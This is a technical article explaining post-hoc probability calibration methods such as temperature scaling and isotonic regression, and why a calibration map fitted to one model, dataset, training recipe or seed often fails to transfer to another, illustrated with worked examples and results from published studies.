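# Why post-hoc calibration fixes often fail to transfer: dependence on the model and on the calibration set

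## What post-hoc calibration does and what its result depends on

A probabilistic classifier attaches a probability to each prediction, such as 0.9 that a scan shows a tumour or 0.6 that a message is spam. It is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, so that about 80 percent of the cases with a score of 0.8 turn out positive. Many trained models are not calibrated. Post-hoc calibration (or recalibration) corrects their probabilities without retraining. It compares the model's probabilities with the outcomes on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the model did not train on, and fits a function, called the calibration map, that adjusts the probabilities to be more accurate. This takes little computation and often works well on fresh data from the same source. It is much less reliable when the same map is applied to another model,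 another dataset or data from a later year.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 percent, a rate of 53 percent, so forecasts in this range were somewhat too low. Calibration is a property of a long run of cases, so no single forecast could have shown this.

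### Measuring the gap

A neural network that chooses among K classes first computes one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ … z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability is σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 0.95 has a logit of ln 19, about 2.94. The model's confidence is its highest class probability.

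A reliability diagram makes miscalibration visible. One sorts the test cases into bins of similar confidence and plots, for each bin, the share of correct predictions against the average confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one lies below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m, n is the total number of cases, accₘ is the accuracy in the bin and confₘ is its average confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 15 bins and found an ECE of 16.5 percent for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 4.9 percent for a five-layer network of an older design. ECE estimates are biased, and the bias varies with the sample size and the choice of bins.

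ECE can also be close to zero for a useless map, such as one that ignores the model and gives every case the overall frequency of positives. Proper scores penalize such a map for failing to distinguish between cases. A proper score is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. One example is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; with more than two classes, the score sums the squares over the classes. Another is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class.

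Any proper score splits into two parts. Let C be the actual frequency of positives among cases that share the same score f(X). For the Brier score the split reads

E[(f(X) − Y)²] = E[(f(X) − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)]

The term with f(X) − C is the calibration error, which measures how far the scores lie from the frequencies. The term with C(1 − C) is the refinement error, which is large when positives and negatives share the same scores and is zero when the scores separate them completely. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, with ten cases in three classes and a model that gives only two distinct forecasts, the Brier score is 0.71, of which 0.19 is calibration error and 0.52 is refinement error.

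A post-hoc map can remove the calibration error of 0.19 but none of the refinement error of 0.52. The map receives only the model's output, so it gives two cases with the same output the same corrected probability, even if their inputs differ. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that the refinement error equals the lowest loss that any function of the model's output could reach, and that the calibration error is the rest of the model's loss. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, points out that refinement stays the same if the map sends different outputs to different probabilities, but can get worse if the map merges them, as happens when a map always returns the overall frequency.

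### The standard maps

Most post-hoc calibration uses one of six families of maps. In the table, z denotes the logits, p a raw probability and K the number of classes.

| Method | Corrected probability | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | softmax(z / T) | 1 |
| Platt scaling (two classes) | σ(a·z + b) | 2 |
| Vector scaling | softmax of aₖ·zₖ + bₖ | 2K |
| Matrix scaling | softmax(Wz + b), with W a K × K matrix | K(K + 1) |
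| Histogram binning | share of positives among calibration cases in the same bin as p | one per bin |
| Isotonic regression | m(p), the non-decreasing step function with the smallest Σ(yᵢ − m(pᵢ))² | one per step; the data set the number of steps |

A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards an even split, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Platt scaling adds an offset, which moves every case's log-odds in the same direction. Vector and matrix scaling extend this to many classes, while the last two methods use frequencies observed in the data instead of a formula. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear map of the logits that never changes which class has the highest probability. Matrix scaling can change it and so reduce accuracy.

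Developers usually train the model, freeze its weights and run it over the calibration set. They choose the map's parameters to minimize the loss on that set, using log loss for the four scaling methods and squared error for isotonic regression. Then they evaluate the corrected probabilities on a test set that they used for neither training nor fitting. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for fitting the map and 10,000 for testing. They also stated the assumption behind the protocol, which is that all three sets come from the same distribution.

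Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a correction for deep networks. On the 110-layer network, fitting a single number, the temperature, reduced the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. Histogram binning reduced it to 2.7 percent and isotonic regression to 5.0 percent. Matrix scaling, which fitted 10,100 parameters on 5,000 images, raised it to 25.5 percent. Vector scaling can fit a different multiplier for each class, but the fitted multipliers came out almost equal. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was close to one-dimensional, meaning that the networks were too confident by roughly the same factor everywhere.

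Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether a set of binary forecasts was calibrated. The method is now an option in the widely used software library Scikit-learn, and researchers also apply it to language models. The case for preferring a single parameter has weakened since 2017. *CalArena* covers nearly 2,000 pairs of model and dataset and ranks methods by the Brier score. The multiclass method that did best on average has as many parameters as matrix scaling, but penalties keep them small when data are scarce. On the largest set of two-class problems, which uses classical models on tabular data, no method improved consistently on the raw probabilities. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises work by Minderer and colleagues, who found that vision transformers tend to be better calibrated than convolutional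 networks on familiar data. A few models are now underconfident, such as the two brain-scan classifiers in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), which needed an average temperature of 0.62. Each *CalArena* experiment fits and tests on the same dataset with the same frozen model, so its rankings don't show how well any of these maps would work on another dataset or model.

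### The ideal map belongs to one model and one distribution

All these methods aim at the same target. For a two-class model f, the map that would calibrate it perfectly is

c(p) = P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p)

The true calibration map gives, for each score p, the share of positives among all inputs to which the model assigns that score. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) use this term in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* and stress that every classifier has its own map. The definition also covers multiclass problems if Y = 1 means "the top prediction was correct" and p is the confidence.

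The formula depends on the model f, which determines which inputs share a score, and on the joint distribution of X and Y, which determines how common those inputs are and how often they are positive. It has no separate term for the type of network or the field of application, so a temperature of 2 is not a fixed property of an architecture. Mattei and Loureiro show that, at the best temperature, the average log loss on the calibration set equals the average log loss implied by the corrected probabilities. The temperature therefore reflects how overconfident this model was on these examples.

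One can now write down everything that may go wrong. Let ĉ be the map somebody fitted. Let c̄ be the best map in the same family, the one an unlimited calibration set would have produced. Let c be the ideal map for the model and distribution behind the calibration set, and c′ the ideal map for the model and distribution on which people use the correction. For every score p,

ĉ(p) − c′(p) = [ĉ(p) − c̄(p)] + [c̄(p) − c(p)] + [c(p) − c′(p)]

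The difference ĉ − c̄ comes from having too few labels. If a calibration set holds 100 cases with a score of 0.95 and their true success rate is 81 percent, the observed rate will often fall between 77 and 85 percent, and the fitted temperature then ranges from about 2.4 to about 1.7. Mattei and Loureiro describe an extreme case in which the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set. The log loss then keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero, and the fit pushes every confidence to 1. This can happen with just a small set and a good model. Forbidding temperatures below 1, or smoothing the fit slightly, prevents it.

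The difference c̄ − c arises when the family of maps is too simple to correct the error. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues describe a model that outputs 0.6 where the true frequency is 0.5, and 0.9 where it is 0.99, so it is overconfident in the middle and underconfident at the top. Raising 0.9 to 0.99 takes a temperature of about 0.48, but the same temperature moves 0.6 to 0.70, further from the truth. More data does not help, because no single temperature can correct both errors. *Rethinking Early Stopping*, by the same group, shows that a single temperature is exactly right for a linear model on two equally common classes if the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread and the two centres lie symmetrically about zero. If one class is more common, the exact correction also needs an offset, so the number of parameters needed depends on the data even in this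 simple setting.

A richer family reduces this error but usually increases the error from scarce labels, as the matrix-scaling result on CIFAR-100 showed. Kängsepp and colleagues think this trade-off cannot be avoided entirely, though they find workable compromises.

The difference c − c′ appears when the model or the distribution changes between fitting and use. Neither more calibration data from the old setting nor a better family of maps reduces it. A new model groups the inputs differently, so "all inputs with a score of 0.95" is a different set of inputs. A new distribution can change c even if each input keeps the same score and true probability P(Y = 1 | X), because c(p) is the average of these probabilities over all inputs with the score p, and the weights in that average depend on the mix of inputs.

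*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) describes a predictor that gives 50 percent for heads, either because the coin is fair or because the predictor cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. Suppose, in the second case, that one coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. If both are equally common, the 50 percent forecast is perfectly calibrated. If the first coin becomes three times as common as the second, heads come up 70 percent of the time and the forecast is 20 points too low, even though neither coin has changed. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) covers the general case, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same.

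A recalibration map stays calibrated when the mix of inputs changes if all inputs with the same score have the same true probability, because an average of equal numbers does not depend on the weights. Grouping loss is the loss that comes from giving the same score to inputs with different true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (2022) proves that a perfect or invertible recalibration leaves this loss unchanged, so recalibration cannot remove this source of vulnerability to a new mix of inputs. Knowing how the mix has changed can help. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) shows that, under suitable conditions, reweighting the calibration examples to resemble the new inputs restores approximate calibration, but that no such guarantee is possible when the shift is unknown and arbitrarily irregular.

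The three differences can be positive or negative, so they can cancel when added. A calibration map may therefore perform well in a new setting either because it fits that setting or because its errors offset each other.

### One temperature, two models

Suppose models A and B both have a confidence of 0.95 on some two-class cases, where A is right 81 percent of the time and B 97 percent. An engineer fits a temperature for A and obtains T = 2. This halves the logit of 0.95 from 2.94 to 1.47, and σ(1.47) = 0.81, so A is now calibrated on these cases. If the engineer uses the same temperature for B, its confidence also falls to 0.81, well below its accuracy of 97 percent.

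| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Confidence before | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Confidence after T = 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Gap before | 14 points | 2 points |
| Gap after | 0 points | 16 points |
| Brier score before | 0.1735 | 0.0295 |
| Brier score after | 0.1539 | 0.0536 |
| Refinement error, before and after | 0.1539 | 0.0291 |

B was slightly underconfident and needed a temperature of about 0.85. Using A's temperature instead increases B's gap from 2 points to 16 and nearly doubles its Brier score, with the increase in Brier score coming entirely from calibration error. The average gap across the two models is 8 points both before and after the correction.

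The two columns could also represent a single model in two hospitals, or on last year's and this year's data, with a success rate of 81 percent in one and 97 percent in the other. The arithmetic is the same. Because the raw output is 0.95 in both columns, the difference can't be detected without labels.

Fitted temperatures vary at least as widely across real models. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six open language models whether a content moderator should flag each item in a balanced set of roughly 1,400. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half, over 20 random splits. Every model was overconfident, and its own temperature reduced its ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But the temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A raw confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.85 with OLMo's temperature and 0.62 with Llama's. The items, prompt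 and fitting method were identical, so the differences come from the models.

### What people do with the corrected number

Calibrated probabilities matter because people set thresholds on them. By the standard rule, which Silva Filho and colleagues give, if a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case, one should act only when the probability exceeds 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. This threshold needs no further tuning if 80 percent of the cases assigned a probability of 0.8 are in fact positive.

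A calibration map fitted to one model can make another model underconfident or overconfident. Suppose a company lets a model act alone when its confidence is above 0.9 and sends all other cases to a person. A's temperature lowers B's confidence to 0.81 on all the cases from the example, so a person has to review them, although B gets 97 in 100 right. Applying B's temperature of 0.85 to A is more dangerous. It raises A's confidence from 0.95 to 0.97, so the cases go through without review and 19 in 100 are wrong, when a confidence of 0.97 implies 3.

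The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common harmful items are. In Hu's test, half of the items were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged about 92 percent of the harmful items and 85 percent of the benign ones, so roughly 52 percent of its flags were correct. On a platform where one item in ten is harmful, only about 11 percent would be correct at the same two rates. A temperature fitted on the balanced items would still produce confidence scores suited to the 52 percent.

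Some uses avoid these problems because they need only the order of the cases, which any strictly increasing map preserves. Temperature scaling of a two-class model is strictly increasing, as is Platt scaling with a positive slope. With such a map, even a wrong one, a rule such as "send the least confident half to a reviewer" picks the same cases as it would with the raw scores. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study models that answer above a confidence threshold and abstain below it. They find that monotone calibration does little to improve the trade-off between accuracy and the share of cases answered, since it rarely alters the ranking. Hu's figures are consistent with this. When reviewers took the least confident half, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3 to 8.4 percent for Gemma-2-9B. For OLMo-2-7B it was still 24.7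 percent, even though OLMo had one of the lowest ECEs of the six models before any correction.

Post-hoc calibration can still change how cases rank by confidence. Isotonic regression is non-decreasing but has flat steps, so it creates ties between cases with different raw scores. With three or more classes, even temperature scaling can reorder cases. For example, a case with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 initially ranks above one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At T = 0.5, their highest probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second case ranks higher.

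It also does not extend to comparisons between models. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) compares calibrated confidences across models to estimate which model is more likely to be right on a given problem. This works if each model has its own map. With A's temperature applied to both, A and B each report 0.81, so a system choosing between them would treat them as tied even though one is right 16 points more often than the other.

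## One correction applied to many networks: architecture, training recipe and random seed

A neural network can be well calibrated straight after training and still respond poorly to a post-hoc correction. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, reported this for regularised networks, which are trained with a loss that discourages very confident outputs. Before any correction, these networks had a much lower ECE than networks trained in the ordinary way, but after temperature scaling the ordinary networks usually had the lower ECE. Wang and colleagues therefore call regularised networks better calibrated before correction but less calibratable, where calibratability is how well calibrated a model can become after a post-hoc correction.

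If this is right, developers who choose the network with the lower raw ECE may end up with the one that is worse calibrated after correction. The same experiments are also relevant to transfer because they show how much the fitted temperature changes when only the training loss is different.

### Calibrated or calibratable

Wang and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on three image datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100. For text, they trained an eight-layer convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts on 20 topics. They used ordinary cross-entropy (the log loss) and three regularised alternatives, and ran each combination of dataset and loss five times. Label smoothing changes the correct class's probability in the training labels from 1 to 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other class's from 0 to ε/K.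 The L1 penalty adds a multiple of the summed absolute logits to the loss. Focal loss multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the true class, so examples the network already classifies confidently count for less.

For each regulariser and dataset, they kept the strength that gave the lowest ECE on the test data. This makes the regularised networks' uncorrected ECE look better than it should. They then chose the best temperature using separate validation data, and also tried histogram binning with 15 bins. The table gives averages over the five runs, with ECE in percent.

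| Dataset | Training loss | Raw ECE | Fitted temperature | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Cross-entropy | 3.03 | 1.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| | Label smoothing | 1.84 | 1.11 | 1.35 | 0.70 |
| | L1 penalty | 1.85 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.73 |
| | Focal loss | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 6.43 | 2.51 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| | Label smoothing | 2.72 | 0.96 | 2.54 | 0.94 |
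| | L1 penalty | 2.93 | 0.95 | 2.71 | 1.16 |
| | Focal loss | 3.00 | 0.76 | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 19.53 | 2.19 | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| | Label smoothing | 2.27 | 1.04 | 1.37 | 2.01 |
| | L1 penalty | 8.07 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 1.56 |
| | Focal loss | 2.34 | 0.97 | 2.14 | 1.83 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Cross-entropy | 20.82 | 4.18 | 3.11 | 2.52 |
| | Label smoothing | 5.85 | 1.06 | 5.22 | 2.67 |
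| | L1 penalty | 13.31 | 1.48 | 2.71 | 2.61 |
| | Focal loss | 3.82 | 0.89 | 3.77 | 3.16 |

Before temperature scaling, the networks trained with cross-entropy have the highest ECE on every dataset. After it, they have lower ECE than the networks trained with a regularised loss in 11 of 12 comparisons, all except the L1 penalty on 20 Newsgroups. Two of the 11 are practically ties, because label smoothing on CIFAR-100 and focal loss on SVHN trail by less than 0.1 points and the standard deviation between runs is around 0.2. The difference is much clearer on CIFAR-10, where temperature scaling removes most of the cross-entropy network's ECE and almost none of the label-smoothed network's. A deeper, 110-layer network gave similar results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

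Focal loss also made the networks less accurate, so the focal-loss rows should be read with some caution. Accuracy fell from 64.6 to 60.4 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9 to 59.2 percent on 20 Newsgroups. Label smoothing and the L1 penalty changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on every dataset.

### What regularisation may remove

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to regularisation removing information that a later correction would need. In their account, regularisation brings average confidence over the whole dataset into line with average accuracy, but blurs the difference between easy and hard cases.

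The formula for label smoothing shows how this can happen. With ε = 0.05 and ten classes, the loss on a training image is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.955 and every other class 0.005. The correct logit then exceeds each of the others by ln(0.955 / 0.005), or 5.25. This target is the same for a sharp photograph of a ship and a blurred one that could be a bird. Without smoothing, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap between the logits grows, so an image that the network learned early can reach a much larger gap than one it learned late.

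To look for this effect, Wang and colleagues recorded when the network learned each training image of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They counted an image as learned from the epoch (one pass through the training data) after which the network always classified it correctly. Networks tend to learn easy examples first, so a late epoch suggests a hard image. The images' highest logits covered a wide range with cross-entropy but a narrow one with label smoothing and the L1 penalty, which made images learned early hard to tell from those learned late.

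A narrow band of logits does no harm by itself. If a regulariser halved every logit, a temperature of 0.5 would restore them exactly. Information is lost only when cases with different chances of being correct get the same output, which raises the refinement error. ECE does not measure refinement. Wang and colleagues base their comparison on ECE and accuracy, not on the Brier score or log loss after correction, so the loss of information is still only inferred from the logits of training images.

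The last column of the table suggests a simpler cause for much of the effect. On CIFAR-10, the label-smoothed network has an ECE of 2.54 percent after temperature scaling but only 0.94 percent after histogram binning. With the L1 penalty, the ECE is 2.71 percent after temperature scaling and 1.16 percent after binning. Binning can lower confidence in one range and raise it in another, which a single temperature cannot do. Most of the error remaining after temperature scaling therefore came from a map of the wrong shape, the difference c̄ − c. The reliability diagrams are consistent with this, since they show that the regularised networks were still overconfident in their least certain predictions after temperature scaling.

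There is good evidence, at least on CIFAR-10, that regularisation makes networks harder to correct with a temperature. The evidence that it makes them harder to calibrate with post-hoc methods in general is weaker. Cross-entropy also has the lowest ECE after histogram binning on all four datasets, but it leads the best regularised network by just 0.02 to 0.3 points.

More overconfidence before temperature scaling does not always mean better calibration afterwards. Wang and colleagues built an "inverse" focal loss, −(1 + p)^γ · log p, which gives more weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. It usually increased the raw ECE, as they intended. After temperature scaling, it did better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On SVHN, cross-entropy already gave good results, and on 20 Newsgroups, the smallest of the four training sets, a mild version of the ordinary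 focal loss did best.

### The same comparison on 117,702 networks

Four datasets and two network designs are limited evidence. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied the question on a far larger scale, using trained networks from NATS-Bench, a public collection made for research on automatic network design.

The collection has two parts. In the first, the networks differ in the wiring of a small building block with six connections. Each connection holds one of five operations: two sizes of convolution, average pooling, a plain copy, or nothing. This allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are truly different. In the second part, the wiring is fixed and each of five layers has one of eight widths, from 8 to 64 channels, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 architectures. Together the two parts contain 39,234 architectures. Each has three trained versions,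 one for CIFAR-10, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet16-120, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection with tiny images in 120 classes, which brings the total to the 117,702 networks.

Tao and colleagues split the original test sets, using 20 percent to fit a temperature for each network and 80 percent to measure the result. For each of the two CIFAR datasets, that is 2,000 images for fitting and 8,000 for testing. They computed ECE before and after scaling, using between 5 and 500 bins.

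They compared rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of network pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means that knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other.

Across the 6,466 network architectures on CIFAR-10, the correlation between ECE before and after temperature scaling was nearly zero, so a low ECE before scaling did not indicate a low ECE after it. Results were similar on the other two datasets, for the 1,000 most accurate networks, and for a separate group of 11 vision transformers.

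Tao and colleagues present this as an extension of what Wang and colleagues found, but the two results are different. If lowering raw ECE reduced calibratability, the correlation should be negative, not zero. The benchmark also varies the architecture but not the strength of regularisation, so it doesn't test the effect of a regulariser. A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to doing so. Tao and colleagues trained six well-known convolutional networks with three different losses, and on CIFAR-100 the correlation was negative. But six networks give only 15 pairs per loss, so this is a hint at most.

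The architectures' calibration ranking also changed from one dataset to another. ECE on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with ECE on CIFAR-100, although both datasets consist of small photographs in the same format, and none with ECE on ImageNet16-120. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 was negative. The correlation was somewhat stronger between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, the two harder datasets. Because the networks were trained afresh on each dataset, these comparisons show that calibration is not a property of the architecture alone, but they don't show how calibration changes when a trained network is applied to new images.

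On ImageNet16-120, raw ECE rose from about 3 to 8 percent as the layers became wider, but on CIFAR-10 width made only a modest difference. After widening a network, a developer may therefore need a very different correction on one dataset and almost the same one on another.

Even fitting the correction separately to each network does not guarantee an improvement. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested medical image classifiers built on pretrained models that link images with text. On photographs of the retina, temperature scaling raised average ECE from 4.44 to 6.57 percent for a CLIP vision transformer, from 3.88 to 6.59 for BioMedCLIP and from 6.69 to 10.07 for MedCLIP. The average also rose for a CLIP residual network, from 5.82 to 6.66, but the effect varied by dataset. Its ECE fell from 10.67 to 6.87 percent on Messidor and rose from 2.89 to 7.96 on EyePACS.

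A temperature fitted on images from the same distribution as the test images should rarely worsen calibration that much. The calibration set may have been small, or its mix of classes may have differed from the test set's, but the benchmark does not isolate the cause.

### How much of the ranking is noise

The near-zero correlation could arise without any trade-off between calibration and calibratability. If temperature scaling brings every network close to perfect calibration, the remaining differences between networks are so small that their ranking depends mostly on chance.

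A rough calculation shows that chance is large enough for this. Even a perfectly calibrated network has an ECE above zero on a finite test set, because the observed accuracy in a bin of n cases scatters around the true rate p. The average size of the gap is about

0.8 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

A perfectly calibrated network would have an expected ECE of about 0.7 percent on 8,000 test images if 70 percent of the images had a confidence near 0.99 and the other 2,400 were spread evenly over ten bins between 0.35 and 0.95. The gap in each of these ten bins would average about 2 points, and the measured ECE would vary by nearly 0.2 points from one test set to the next. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.95 percent for scaled cross-entropy networks, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points between runs, so a large part of that ECE could be measurement error. Their label-smoothed networks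 had an ECE of 2.54 percent, and noise is too small to explain that difference. It can, however, explain a zero correlation among thousands of similarly trained networks.

The effect of the number of bins also suggests that noise made up most of the measured error in the scaled networks. If a model is badly miscalibrated, using more bins changes its measured ECE little. But with more bins, each bin holds fewer cases, so noise increases, and the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated network grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins. Going from 15 to 100 bins should multiply it by about 2.6, and going from 15 to 500 by about 5.8. Tao and colleagues found that ECE after temperature scaling doubled at 100 bins and quintupled at 500, whereas ECE before scaling was much less sensitive to the number of bins.

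The networks' rankings after scaling were also unstable. A network's rank with 500 bins had almost no correlation with its rank with 100 bins, although the predictions and test images were identical. A ranking that depends this much on the number of bins cannot correlate strongly with anything else, including raw ECE.

This doesn't prove that all the scaled networks were equally good. NATS-Bench contains some very weak architectures, and a single temperature may leave real errors in only some networks. A direct check would be to split the test images in half and rank the scaled networks on each half. If the two rankings agreed, the differences would be real. Comparing log loss after scaling would also help, since it needs no bins and takes refinement into account.

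Rankings can depend on the calibration measure, even for networks that haven't been scaled. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) compared recalibration methods on five image datasets and found that their ranking depended heavily on the measure used. Tao and colleagues found that most measures ranked uncorrected networks similarly, except for a class-by-class measure with equally filled bins, which was negatively correlated with the widely used measures on ImageNet16-120.

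Whether the zero correlation comes from noise or from real differences, raw ECE is a poor guide for choosing a network that will be corrected afterwards. Candidates should be compared after a correction has been fitted to each one separately. Differences of a few tenths of a point in corrected ECE should not decide the choice, at least with test sets of this size.

### One architecture, different training

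The fitted temperatures in the first table show more directly than the ECE figures whether a correction transfers. On CIFAR-10, the same 32-layer network needed a temperature of 2.51 after training with cross-entropy, 0.96 with label smoothing, 0.95 with the L1 penalty and 0.76 with focal loss. On 20 Newsgroups, where the architecture was also held fixed, the temperatures ranged from 0.89 to 4.18.

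Suppose a team fits a temperature of 2.51 to a network trained with cross-entropy, then retrains with label smoothing but keeps the old temperature. If the new network gives one class a probability of 0.90 and a single other class the remaining 0.10, the old temperature lowers the 0.90 to 0.71, whereas the temperature fitted to the new network, 0.96, would have raised it to 0.91. Conversely, applying a temperature of 0.96 to a cross-entropy network leaves it about as overconfident as before, with an ECE of more than 6 percent.

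A regulariser used in place of a post-hoc correction has the same problem, because its strength also has to suit the data. The best value of ε for label smoothing was 0.01 on SVHN, 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on the other two datasets, and small deviations could increase ECE considerably. When Wang and colleagues varied the amount of CIFAR-10 training data, the best strength for each of the three regularisers fell as the training set grew and the networks became more accurate. This would be expected if a regulariser mainly lowers average confidence to match average accuracy. In that case, its strength is a calibration parameter much like the temperature, but changing it requires retraining the network.

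Mixup, another common way to soften a network's confidence, trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. Wang and colleagues cite work by Thulasidasan and colleagues, who found that networks trained with mixup were significantly better calibrated than ordinary ones before any temperature scaling. Like label smoothing, mixup rarely trains the network on a label with a probability of 1, so it might also leave less for a temperature to correct. But Wang and colleagues did not include mixup in their comparison, and the resemblance alone does not show how well calibrated a mixup network would be after scaling. Anyone who combines mixup with temperature scaling should at least fit the temperature on unblended images, since the network will be used on those.

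### When training stops

The correction also depends on when training ends. For every epoch of training the label-smoothed networks, Wang and colleagues computed the lowest ECE that any temperature could achieve on the test data. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, this minimum began to rise clearly around epoch 10 of 200. On CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups, it rose after epochs 100 and 50 respectively, when the training schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth. Stronger smoothing made the rise larger and earlier. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network starts to fit the hard examples at this stage while the regulariser limits its confidence on the easy ones, until the two are difficult to distinguish.

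*Rethinking Early Stopping*, by Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, proposes a general method for choosing the epoch, summarised as "refine, then calibrate". Developers commonly keep the version of a network with the lowest validation loss. That loss consists of calibration error and refinement error, which usually reach their lowest points at different times. The usual rule therefore produces a compromise between the two, even though a post-hoc map could later remove most of the calibration error.

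Suppose a network has the following losses at two epochs:

| | Epoch 40 | Epoch 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement error | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Validation loss | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Loss after perfect recalibration | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The usual rule keeps epoch 40, but epoch 90 is better once both versions are corrected. Berta and colleagues propose choosing the epoch by refinement error alone and calibrating afterwards. One can approximate the refinement error by fitting a temperature at each epoch and recording the remaining loss.

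This approach makes the correction necessary, because the version from epoch 90 has four times the calibration error of the one from epoch 40 and would be the worse choice without it. The temperature for one epoch may also be very wrong for another in the same training run, so the final fit has to come after the choice of epoch.

The method of Berta and colleagues does not directly address what Wang and colleagues saw in label-smoothed networks. It minimises refinement error, whereas Wang and colleagues plotted the calibration error that remains after temperature scaling. A network taken from an epoch with very low refinement error may still need a more flexible correction than a single temperature.

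### The same recipe with another random seed

Two training runs with the same architecture, data and loss can still produce slightly different networks, because the random seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples. A temperature fitted to one of these networks may or may not suit the other.

Published figures mostly describe the spread of raw ECE. This spread was small in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the standard deviation over five cross-entropy runs was about 2 to 5 percent of the mean. Mean ECE was 6.43 percent on CIFAR-10, 19.53 percent on CIFAR-100 and 20.82 percent on 20 Newsgroups, with standard deviations of 0.22, 0.36 and 0.93 points, respectively.

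Adapting a pretrained model with little data can be much less stable. Sharifdeen and colleagues trained each classifier on 16 labelled images per class, keeping the pretrained weights frozen and learning only a small set of parameters that replace a text prompt. They repeated the training with three seeds, using the same data splits and settings. The standard deviation of ECE on retina images was 0.25 points for BioMedCLIP and 0.47 for PLIP, a model pretrained on pathology images, but 2.49 for MedCLIP, more than a third of its average ECE of 6.69 percent.

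Fine-tuned language models show an even wider contrast. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a fine-tuning method to reduce the overconfidence that training on human preferences often causes. They fine-tuned four models on general instructions and tested them on multiple-choice questions, with three seeds per model and the same settings each time.

| Model | ECE before fine-tuning (%) | Mean ECE over three seeds (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
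|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 14.9 | 12.1 |

The seed hardly mattered for Vicuna and OLMo, but for Llama and Mistral the standard deviation of ECE across three runs was nearly as large as the mean. In the study's main comparison, Mistral's ECE of 8.2 percent comes from a single run, and Jin and colleagues advise caution about that figure. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but they show that two fine-tuned copies of the same model can differ greatly in calibration.

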